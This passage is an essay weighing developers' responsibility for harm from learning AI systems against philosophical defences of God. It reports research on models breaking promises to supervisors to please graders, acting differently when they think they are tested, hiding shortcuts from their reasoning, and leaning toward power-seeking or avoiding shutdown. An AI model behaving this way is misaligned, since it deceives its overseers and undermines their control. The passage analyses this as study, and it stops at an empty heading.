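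Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher of religion, argues that God could decree that one of several things should happen and leave which one to chance. Some events, including terrible ones, might then be no part of God's plan. If a falling branch kills a child, there may be no reason why it fell on that child, although God had a reason for making a world in which such accidents happen. Believers then don't have to look for a purpose behind every death, but the decision to make such a world becomes more important, because it is now the only thing God can give a reason for. Similarly, a taxi company that can't tell a parent why an accident happened to their daughter still owes an explanation for having its taxis on the road.

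### Causing and permitting

Leibniz's defence depends on a distinction, which most people accept, between causing harm and permitting it. Pushing a man into a canal is worse than walking past while he drowns, though walking past may be very bad. The passer-by had nothing to do with his being in the water, and a duty to prevent every harm we can would take up nearly all our time.

These reasons hardly apply to a maker who designed the creature, chose its surroundings and could step in. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that we can "allow" something to happen either by failing to stop it or by removing an obstacle that was holding it back. An engineer who opens a sluice gate allows the water through in the second way. But if the engineer also built the dam, put it above a village and can close the gate again, it would be absurd to say that they merely allowed the flood.

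The distinction between committing harm and allowing it has more force when another responsible agent acts between the original decision and the harm. If a parole board releases a prisoner who then robs a shop, the board allowed the robbery and the prisoner committed it. But the board did not form the prisoner's character or choose where the shop would be, and it can't follow him down the street. Each of these facts makes it easier to excuse the board, and none of them applies to a maker in full control of its creature.

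Bayle also doubted that God could merely permit anything. In the passage Hickson translates, Bayle's character objects that a creature which exists "constantly and totally through the action of God" can't be the real source of its own choices. No developer is that involved in what a system does, but some are more involved than others. When a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, its computers produce every answer and it can turn them off. If it instead publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, other people run the model and the company can't recall it. A company that publishes the weights can more plausibly say it only permitted a later misuse. But it chose to give up control, so it has to defend the decision to publish.

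### Intending and foreseeing

A maker can also say that it foresaw the harm without intending it. The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral theology, permits an act with a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person does not intend the bad effect as a goal or as a means, and the good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one. For example, a doctor may give a cancer patient a drug that will make her hair fall out.

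The philosopher Nicolas Malebranche defended God along these lines. The New World Encyclopedia's *Pierre Bayle* describes his view that God wanted to combine a good world with simple ways of running it, and that evil was a foreseen but unintended result. Bayle used the example of the mother against him. She encourages her daughters to be virtuous and doesn't intend them to give in to temptation, but she sends them into it knowing they will give in. Her good intentions don't excuse her because she has no good enough reason for sending them.

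Developers gain little from this distinction, since hardly anyone accuses them of wanting people to get hurt. It clears them of the worst charge, which Bayle makes against God with his example of the silk cord. But they still have to meet the doctrine's last condition, that the good is important enough to justify the harm, and they can't meet it by describing their intentions.

Learning by error can also make it unclear whether a harm is a side effect. A company that puts an unfinished warehouse robot to work in order to collect its mistakes wants the mistakes but not the damage. The robot learns the same lesson from a failed grip whether the parcel contains a cushion or a vase, so a broken vase is a side effect. But suppose the company could teach a robot how hard it may safely hold a person's arm only by recording the occasions when it bruised someone. The company could not then say that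 it merely foresaw the bruises, because they would be its means of teaching the robot, much as the father in Bayle's example needs the broken arm to show off his skill.

### From foreknowledge to risk

Developers have no foreknowledge of a learning system's individual acts, but testing gives them something like middle knowledge, because it shows what the system would do in a situation before any real person is in it. This knowledge has large gaps. It covers only the situations that somebody thought to test, and a simulated street differs from a real one. If the system's output depends partly on chance, a test can show only how often it does something. How well testing can predict behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer varies between systems.

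A developer whose test has revealed a danger is in much the same position as the givers in Bayle's examples. Suppose a taxi's software fails to stop for a person in a wheelchair in 30 out of 100 simulated crossings, and the company releases it anyway. If a taxi then hits someone in a wheelchair, the company knew enough to be to blame, even though it did not know that this particular accident would happen.

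In situations that nobody has tested, the developer is more like the God of open theism, because it did not have the particular accident in view when it made its decision. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the developer was right to impose the risk, and on whom, than whether it allowed that accident. The answer depends on what the developer knew, or should have known, when it released the system, not on how things turned out. A company that took an unreasonable risk still did wrong even if no harm followed, and a company may not be to blame for harm that resulted from a reasonable risk.

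How much a company can honestly say it doesn't know depends on the scale of the release. Suppose that a self-driving taxi injures one pedestrian per ten million miles on average, and that the accidents are independent of one another. The expected number of injuries is the rate multiplied by the distance:

expected injuries = (1 ÷ 10,000,000) × miles driven

A prototype that drives 100,000 miles has an expected 0.01 injuries, or about a 1% chance of injuring anyone. For a fleet that drives a billion miles, the expected number is 100, and the chance of injuring nobody is e<sup>−100</sup>, or about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. The company with the fleet doesn't know whom its taxis will injure, but it is virtually certain that they will injure people.

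This doesn't make the company as bad as someone who hands a knife to a murderer. If human drivers would have injured 200 pedestrians over the same distance, the fleet may be a great improvement. But because the company was nearly certain of the total, it can't plead ignorance and has to justify deploying the fleet. Leibniz's argument is useful here, provided that the company has evidence for the comparison with human drivers and doesn't just assume it is favorable.

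### Who bears the risk

Leibniz had little sympathy for people who asked why they should be the ones to suffer. Since evils had to exist, he wrote, somebody had to suffer them, and anyone else would have had the same complaint. A driverless taxi company can't give this answer as easily, because it chooses who will be at risk. It decides which town gets the first taxis, whether they drive past the school when children are leaving, and whether they start on empty roads or busy ones.

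It also matters whether the people at risk agreed to it and what they get in return. A passenger in a self-driving car accepts some risk in exchange for a ride, but a pedestrian may be put at risk without agreeing to it or getting a ride. Bayle thought God was more answerable for the misery that free will causes because people never asked for it than he would have been if they had begged for it. Leibniz replied that asking makes no difference to God, who knows better than we do what we need. Even if that is a good reply about God, a developer who said it about pedestrians would sound arrogant.

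Consent can't be an absolute requirement. Everyone who drives a car puts strangers at risk without asking them, and we accept this partly because most of us benefit from roads and impose the same risk on others. That defence is weaker when a company collects the profit and people who never use its product bear the risk. Bayle had a similar complaint about God. According to Solère, he thought God seemed to have put his own advantage before what was right, by preferring a disorderly world that displayed more of his glory to a well-ordered one that displayed less.

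### Why God cannot be negligent

God and developers differ most in why they might be ignorant. On all three views, God knows everything there is to know. In open theism, he doesn't know future choices, but only because there is nothing yet to know, so looking harder would not have helped. He might have taken too great a risk, but he could not have taken it carelessly. Developers can take a risk carelessly, for example by skipping a test, misreading a result or forgetting to ask what happens when it snows.

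Suppose two companies release taxis that fail to recognise children in Halloween costumes. One spent months looking for faults of this kind and missed this one, while the other never looked. Both were equally ignorant of the fault, but the second may be negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. The old debate about God's responsibility for harm doesn't help us tell the two companies apart, because nobody in it had to ask whether God should have found out more before he began.

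## What can developers know in advance about a system that learns?

A company that looks for faults before release will find some and miss others, and whether it can plead ignorance of those it missed depends on what its search could have found. Matthias thought that the maker of a learning machine could find out very little that matters from such a search. In a footnote, he concedes that developers can predict the machine's behavior statistically, and might know, for example, that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance. But he says that a statistical fact does not guarantee against errors and is therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

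Given the 97% figure, a manufacturer that has installed 10,000 of these elevators should expect about 300 to fall short. It doesn't know which ones, but it knows enough to decide whether 300 is acceptable and to warn the buyers. The figure guarantees nothing about any particular elevator, but it is odd to require a guarantee before discussing who is responsible for errors, because a manufacturer that had one would have no errors to be responsible for.

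### One in a million, 20 million times a day

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines once in a million uses, and people use it 20 million times a day. The expected number of harmful answers is:

20,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 20 per day

If the failures are independent, the chance of a day without a failure is about e<sup>−20</sup>, or one in 500 million. On roughly 95% of days, there will be between 12 and 29 failures. As with the taxi fleet, the developer doesn't know who will be harmed.

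Real failures often cluster. If the harmful answers come from a faulty update, or from a question that spreads on social media, there may be none for weeks and then hundreds in an afternoon. The developer can't count on a steady 20 a day, but if the average rate is right, it should still expect about 7,300 in a year.

### What clean tests leave open

The calculation depends on knowing the failure rate, which is hard to find. A developer who tests this chatbot in 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing the bad advice even once.

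Those answers still put a limit on how bad the chatbot can be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when tests have found no failures. After 10,000 tests without a harmful answer, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the public uses the chatbot 20 million times a day, there could be as many as 6,000 harmful answers daily, though the true number may be 20 or even zero. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million clean tests. Lowering it to one expected harmful answer a day would take 60 million, as many conversations as the public has with the chatbot in three days.

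The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Ten thousand polite questions in English provide little evidence of how the chatbot will treat a frightened parent typing in Tagalog. Developers often deliberately concentrate their tests on questions they expect to cause trouble. A clean result on these questions is better evidence of safety than the rule suggests, but it is hard to quantify how much better.

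### A bound that expires

Learning after release weakens even this bound, because the system in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. Matthias's argument is strongest here. He points out that the developer hands part of the control to the operating environment, including all its users, and that nobody can predict their influence.

Suppose an update changes the chatbot's answer in only one use in a thousand. That is 20,000 answers a day, and the old tests provide no direct evidence about any of them. It is very unlikely that all 20,000 are harmful, but the developer can no longer use the tests to rule that out, so the upper bound on harmful answers rises from 6,000 a day to 26,000. Testing again after each update would restore the bound, but a product like Cursor's Tab model, which changes several times a day, would need the full set of tests each time. If the system keeps a separate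 memory for each user, there will soon be as many versions as users, and the developer will have tested hardly any of them.

If a system keeps learning, its developers know less about it each week unless they keep checking it. They can foresee this because they chose to let it keep learning.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three counts each test as a pass or a fail, so it ignores how likely a passed test was to fail. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities from a small set of tests to predict failures in a large deployment.

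The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, they had a model write 100,000 requests designed to get instructions for making it. They then calculated the probability that the model under test would respond to each request with a particular harmful answer. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, they took the ten with the highest probabilities and converted each probability p into a score:

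score = −log(−log p)

The highest scores rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers could extend this line to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 or 90,000 requests would be, even if the model had refused every request in the small sample.

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on 900 requests, came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the combinations tested, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. This difference matters because an underestimate makes a developer think a system is safer than it is.

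Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, the kind a business gives a model to make it a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how strongly the worst of these would push a model towards seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts were wrong by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

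A developer can therefore sometimes predict a failure that has never happened, which Matthias's argument does not allow for. But someone must decide what counts as a harmful answer before anyone can calculate its probability. The forecast also assumes that the public's requests will resemble the test requests, but people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses. The researchers checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the sample, and going from 1,000 tests to 20 million uses is a jump of 20,000 times. They expect the line to continue that far, but checking would take millions of requests.

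### Tendencies that grow during training

Developers can also watch a tendency develop during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning for language models, an automated grader scores the answers. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader rewards, instead of what its users or developers want. The tendency is hard to detect because the model behaves as they want whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour.

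To separate them, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They started with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then faced a programming task that it needed a certain editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

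| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a high score. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tracked harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, through four stages of training on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence on the model grew as training went on, while the model's behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

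The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does mean that developers can't infer their own model's tendencies from someone else's model.

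Reward-seeking also undermines the rule of three. If a model keeps its promises because it thinks a grader is watching, its test conversations are not a fair sample of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a question about graders and users as a test and give the answer they think the testers want. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

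### Which traits training favours

Developers can measure a trend more easily than they can explain it, but an explanation would let them predict it before training starts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for separating and measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

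Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model trains on 100 kinds of task. A trick for passing one kind of programming test earns a reward only on that kind. A habit of tailoring its work to what the grader rewards can earn a reward on all 100, so training can strengthen that habit much more often. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start.

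A toy model is weak evidence about real systems, and the field is young. But if the prediction holds up, reward-seeking would be a foreseeable side effect of the developers' own choice to vary the training. They have good commercial reasons for that choice, since varied training makes a model useful for more things.

How well developers can predict the outcome of training also depends on which outcome they want to predict. In experiments on 13 models, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen, 2026) extrapolated the final change in a model's weights from a short early stretch of training. The extrapolated weights kept more than 96% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. But a developer who could predict a model's score on reasoning problems exactly might still not know how it would treat a customer who asks about suicide.

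At the other extreme, Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small model grade its own answers from 0 to 9 and trained it on those grades. All 60 runs used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, yet each turned out somewhat different. One became a Party loyalist, another produced hyphenated word salad, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls the work a toy project. Nobody could have predicted which character a given run would develop, but after the first few runs anyone would have expected the next to be strange. The experimenters had also chosen not to decide what earned a reward, which is how developers normally steer training.

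### Narrow training with broad effects

Some training results have surprised nearly everyone. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a model writing code with security holes without telling the user. When they asked the trained model about unrelated topics, it said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

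Training on insecure code was not enough on its own to make the model hostile on other subjects. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but stayed civil about everything else. The model that turned hostile seems to have picked up something like a bad character from examples of deceiving people, though that is a loose way to describe a change in weights.

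Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising. This is unusually good evidence for an excuse based on ignorance, because the experts gave their ratings before they knew which results were real. People who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it.

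Later experiments, which Højmark and colleagues cite, found that models that learn to cheat on their training tasks also behave worse in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable partly prevents this. The model still cheats, but it behaves less badly in other situations, presumably because cheating no longer involves disobedience.

The size of such effects is still hard to predict. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that other researchers had trained to cheat, and compared each with the original. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the shift towards the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it grew from 2 to 15. A developer who knew of the first result could have predicted the direction of the second but would have badly overestimated its size.

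### A penalty in the wrong place

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes the run, which was small and not part of any product. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled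 (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often in the first run.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. This kind of error especially harms a developer's ability to foresee problems because it damages the tool the developer uses to look for other errors.

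But researchers at OpenAI had reported in 2025 that penalising a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its cheating, so Google had reason to expect the effect if it applied such a penalty. It missed that its own training was applying one. Google's engineers had built that set-up and could inspect it, so this is a weaker excuse than the one available to Betley and colleagues, who encountered a fact about language models that nobody had discovered. To its credit, Google measured what had happened and published it.

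### What kind of failure, and how often

A developer may know both what kind of failure to expect and how often to expect it. Matthias's elevators are an example, and so is the chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in a million uses, if the developer has measured that rate. Like the company with the taxi fleet, the developer then has to argue that the benefits justify the harm, which for the chatbot is 20 bad answers a day.

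More often, a developer knows the kind of failure but not the rate. It may know that chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice, and have seen none in 10,000 tests. Or it may know that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not have measured it yet in the new model. Developers of systems that keep learning tend to be in this position even if they once knew the rate, because the old measurement goes out of date. They can truthfully say that they didn't expect 6,000 harmful answers a day. But if their tests could not rule out 6,000, and they had no other evidence that the rate was lower, they released the system without knowing that it would do less harm than that. They can't claim that no one could have imagined the harm, though what they should have done to find out the rate is a separate question about their duties.

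Developers have the strongest claim to ignorance when nobody knew that kind of failure could happen. Before 2025, a company whose model began producing hostile output after training on careless code would have had a very good excuse. But how many failures count as new depends on how specifically they are described. Any accident is new if described in enough detail and familiar if described vaguely enough. For example, the robot dog's accident is new if described as a robot galloping into that particular child to save its battery, but familiar if described only as a machine hurting someone.

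It seems best to describe a failure at the level where somebody could have taken a precaution against it. The maker of the robot dog needed to foresee only that it might move fast near a child, not that it would gallop, since a speed limit works for any gait. But a company that trained a model on careless code in 2024 might have known that training can have unexpected effects, and this would not have led it to check the model's opinions about enslaving humanity. That problem has since been documented, so a company that does the same thing now can look it up.

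## Is learning through error worth the harm to others?

A developer that knows roughly how often its system will fail can still argue that the failures are worth it because the system learns from them. John Hick defended God in a similar way, arguing that creatures could grow only in a world with real danger and suffering, and that their growth justified the suffering. Philosophers have raised serious objections to Hick's defense, and several are harder for a developer to answer than for a believer.

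### A world with nothing to fear

Hick (1963), in *The Problem of Evil*, thinks people are unfinished and the world is a place of "soul-making", where free beings develop mature characters by coping with real difficulties. He thinks sceptics misunderstand God's purpose when they treat people as finished creatures and ask why the world isn't more comfortable, as if God were a man building a cage for a pet.

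To support this, Hick imagines a world without pain. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, and a child who fell from a height would float to the ground. Gravity would work only some of the time, so there could be no science. Nobody could be brave or generous, because nobody would be in danger or in need. Such a world might be pleasant, but he thinks it would be the worst possible one for forming character.

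God could perhaps have made people brave and generous from the start. Hick answers that virtue won through struggle is worth more than built-in virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension here, since believers don't think God acquired his virtues.

Hick admits that suffering often fails to improve people and leaves them resentful, frightened or selfish. He replies that the world offers opportunities to grow, which people may waste, and that soul-making must continue after death to be more than a partial success. The reply doesn't cover a baby who dies of a disease, since the baby had no such opportunity. There also seems to be far more suffering than anyone needs to build character. If suffering were as useful as Hick says, it would be hard to explain why we are right to vaccinate children against measles.

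### Learning what acts cause

Richard Swinburne, another philosopher of religion, argues that people need real evils to learn what their actions can do. *Swinburne's response to the problem of evil* (Speaks, 2006) quotes passages in which he says that natural processes that produce evils give people knowledge of how to bring about such evils. For example, someone who has seen a neighbour die after eating a certain berry knows how to poison people and how to prevent such poisonings. Without that knowledge, nobody could seriously choose between the two.

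Stump (1983) objected to this argument in *Knowledge, Freedom, and the Problem of Evil*. According to Oxford University Press's *Knowledge, Freedom, and the Problem of Evil Essay Questions*, she thinks Swinburne wrongly assumes that people can learn the consequences of their actions only from experience, when God could give them the knowledge directly. She also denies that this knowledge is valuable enough to justify the evils that supply it.

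Swinburne's position contains a reply to her. He says that only natural processes can teach people what their acts cause "without inhibiting their freedom". Presumably he means that if a voice from heaven announced the result of every act in advance, hardly anyone would dare to do wrong. When people ask why God didn't make the results of bad choices milder, he similarly answers that a God who let people help but not hurt one another would have kept the important decisions for himself.

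Neither reply helps a developer, because a delivery robot's freedom to bump into pedestrians isn't worth protecting. Developers also have no reason to let the robot make the important decisions about other people's safety unless it would decide better than they could.

### Suffering for someone else's lesson

The person who suffers is often not the one who learns. Swinburne accepts this and has suggested that being of use to others is itself good for the victims, even in cases as terrible as the slave trade. Many people find that hard to believe. Some philosophers reply that a good God would allow a person's suffering only if it was good for that person, a condition they call a victim-centred constraint.

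In *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering*, Swinburne (2025) argues that God has the right to impose suffering on us because of what he has given us. Parents may send a child to a school she dislikes, and a state may conscript young adults, without asking permission. Swinburne also thinks that parents in a war zone may allow a painful bone marrow transplant from one twin baby to save the other's life, even though the donor gains nothing from it. He argues that God has greater rights than any parent because he is a far greater benefactor.

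Swinburne sets two limits on this right. The suffering must not outweigh the benefits that the benefactor has given the sufferer and can reasonably be expected to give, and it must be the only way to make some comparable good possible. He calls a good comparable if the expected value of the decision isn't negative. For example, if the good result would be twice as good as the bad one is bad, it must have a probability of at least one in three.

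McNaughton (2002) denies in *Is God (almost) a consequentialist?* that caring for people gives anyone the right to impose great evils on them for a greater good. But even if Swinburne is right, his argument helps developers very little. A robot company hasn't raised the pedestrians it puts at risk, and may never have done anything for them. It also can't make up for a death with a long and happy afterlife, as Swinburne thinks God can. It can pay the victim's family, but paying afterwards doesn't show that allowing the harm was right.

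Swinburne's limits are still a useful test for developers, who have to ask whether the people at risk gain more than they lose, and whether the system could have learned the same thing without hurting anybody.

### Leaving the choice free and blocking the harm

In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, Sterba argues that God could have protected people's freedom without allowing its worst effects. He thinks God might be justified in letting people imagine a crime, intend it, take the first steps and even do minor harm. But he thinks a good God would step in when a torturer is about to hurt a victim, much as a just state would if it had the power.

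Sterba defends this with three requirements. Anyone who can easily prevent horrendous consequences of wrongdoing without violating someone's rights should do so. Nobody should permit such consequences in order to give people goods they would prefer not to have on those terms, such as the chance to comfort the victim of an assault. And nobody should permit them for the sake of a good that could be provided in countless harmless ways.

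Critics reply that if God followed these rules consistently, he would have to remove every evil, leaving people too little to decide and too little experience to judge by. Sterba can answer that his rules cover only serious harm, so people could still learn from smaller mistakes. The dispute then depends on whether people can learn enough from small mistakes, and on how much freedom to choose they keep if the worst choices never succeed.

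For machines, engineers have already built something like Sterba's arrangement. *Guardian* (2025) describes a learning system with an outside rule that marks each possible action, in each situation, as permitted or forbidden:

g(s, a) = 1 if action a is permitted in situation s, and 0 if it is not

The system may explore freely among the permitted actions, but it never takes a forbidden one. The rule works like a barrier that keeps a warehouse robot's arm away from people. It is somewhat stricter than what Sterba requires of God, because it prevents the first step toward harm as well as the harm itself.

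### Must a machine try the harmful action?

Suppose a delivery robot has ten ways of getting past a pedestrian on a narrow sidewalk, and one of them usually knocks the person over. The robot starts with no idea which one that is. In 95% of encounters it does whatever has worked best so far, and in the other 5% it explores by choosing one of the ten at random. Over 100,000 encounters, the expected number of harmful tries from exploration is:

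100,000 × 0.05 × (1 ÷ 10) = 500

After a few falls, the robot has good evidence against the harmful move, but it keeps exploring at the same rate for as long as it runs. In a million encounters, it would try the harmful move about 5,000 times and learn almost nothing from most of those tries.

A robot that starts with no knowledge can't avoid error entirely. If it never tries an option, it can't find out that the option is bad, and if it gives up too soon, a run of bad luck may put it off the best one. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out the least error such a learner can get away with. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gives their result, which is that the learner must try each inferior option a number of times that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, T. When T is large:

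expected tries of an inferior option ≥ roughly ln T ÷ D

D measures how easily the results distinguish that option from the best one. Suppose the best way past a pedestrian works 90% of the time, another works 85%, and a harmful one works 10%. Over 100,000 encounters, the formula gives about 940 tries for the 85% option and about 7 for the harmful one.

These numbers are rough because Lai and Robbins proved their bound for the case where T grows without limit. According to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), the bound may mean little over a limited time if some options are very close to the best. But a terrible option takes far fewer tries to rule out than a mediocre one. Most of the 500 harmful tries therefore come from how the developer told the robot to explore, which the developer could have changed.

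Even the seven tries are necessary only for a "consistent" learner, a condition that *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Known Reward Functions* (2016) points out. A learner's regret is how far it falls short of always choosing the best option, and a consistent learner's regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of steps. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) makes explicit that this must hold for every problem the learner might face. A robot whose makers forbid it to knock people over isn't consistent, because it would do badly in a world where knocking them over was the best way past, but nobody needs a robot that does well in such a world.

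So the theorem supports the claim that learning requires error, but only when nobody knows which options are bad. Developers usually know a lot about which options are bad, and they can give that knowledge to the system, as Stump thought God could give it to people.

Even one irreparable error may be too many. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) explains that without some further assumption, a learner that could make such errors can do no better than guess. Some researchers therefore assume that the learner knows the safety limits from the start. Others give it a safe fallback, such as stopping or asking for help. In practice, the limits aren't always fully known, and stopping isn't always safe, for example on a railway crossing. But a sidewalk robot can usually wait.

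### Moving the mistakes somewhere else

Developers can also change where the harmful tries happen and who is nearby when they do. The robot's 500 tries would turn out very differently under each of these methods:

| Method | What happens to the harmful tries | Who is at risk | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | All 500 happen on the developer's computers | Nobody | Real sidewalks differ from simulated ones |
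| Recorded data | The robot studies past encounters and makes no new tries | Nobody new, though the records may include people who got hurt | The records may not cover a new situation |
| Constrained exploration | A rule forbids the harmful move | People near the robot, within set limits | Nobody thought to forbid some other harmful move |
| Staged release | A few happen early, under supervision, and engineers then remove the move | A small group at first | Rare failures appear only in wider use |

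Staged release works because the robot first attempts a harmful move after about 200 encounters on average. If an engineer is watching and blocks that attempt, the other 499 attempts never happen.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a version of this method. In July 2026 it announced that fully driverless rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver would initially be for its employees. This lets the company choose first passengers who understand the risks, but it doesn't protect pedestrians, who are near the cars from the first day.

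The best argument for letting a system learn in the real world is that simulators leave things out. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) says perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and self-driving cars, because the physics is complex and task-specific data are scarce. A system trained entirely in an imperfect simulator may learn things that are true only in that simulator.

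Recent research has made learning outside a simulator considerably safer. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the system's plans to respect the safety limits in each of several possible models of how the machine and its surroundings behave. They proved that, under certain conditions, this keeps the system safe throughout learning with high probability. The method also worked on real robots.

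Two papers from autumn 2026 give more exact guarantees. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system may exceed its safety limit slightly while it gathers its first estimates. If this phase lasts t episodes and each policy the system tries exceeds the limit by at most d, the total excess is at most d × t. After that, the system stays within the limit with high probability while it explores.

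*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every policy a system tries while learning from people's judgments stays within its limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of learning rounds. With 1,000 rounds and a δ of one in a million, that probability is at least 99.9%.

These results make it much harder to argue that a system must do damage in order to learn. But they all depend on mathematical assumptions that a real street may not satisfy, and on someone having specified the right limits. "Safe" in this research also often means that expected harm stays below a set amount, which can still allow some harm.

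Some errors therefore reach the road. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) describes an empty Waymo taxi that came to a flooded street in San Antonio in April 2026. According to the company, the car detected that the water might be too deep, but it slowed down and kept going. Waymo taxis also drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks.

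Waymo took many of the roads with the highest flood risk out of its service area while it worked on a fix for the flooding problem. It could keep the cars and their passengers away from deep water before the cars had learned about floods.

### Who learns from a mistake?

When an AI system makes mistakes, the developer is often the one who learns from them, though people who say that a system must be allowed to make mistakes usually picture the system itself learning. When Waymo taxis passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, the company updated its software. In Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator says that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. The regulator is now examining whether the fix was adequate. According to The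 Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

If the developer is the one learning, the comparison with soul-making is less flattering. The children getting off the bus run a risk so that a company can improve its product. They are being of use, in Swinburne's sense, but nobody asked them whether they would accept the risk. Others may benefit along with the company, because a better product may protect other children later.

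Society can learn from mistakes too, but only if somebody collects the evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, complains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that US companies must report automated vehicles' crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. A company that withholds its mileage can't very well justify a crash by what the public will learn from it.

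Machines have a great advantage as learners because developers can copy what one machine learns to all the others. Teenagers each have to learn to drive separately and make some of the same mistakes, whereas only one taxi in a fleet of 3,000 has to learn about flooded roads. This makes the first error easier to justify, since the harm can be weighed against many more safe journeys, but there is less excuse for another car repeating it. Copying also spreads faults, which is why a defect in one taxi's software can lead to a recall of thousands.

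### Is anything lost by copying?

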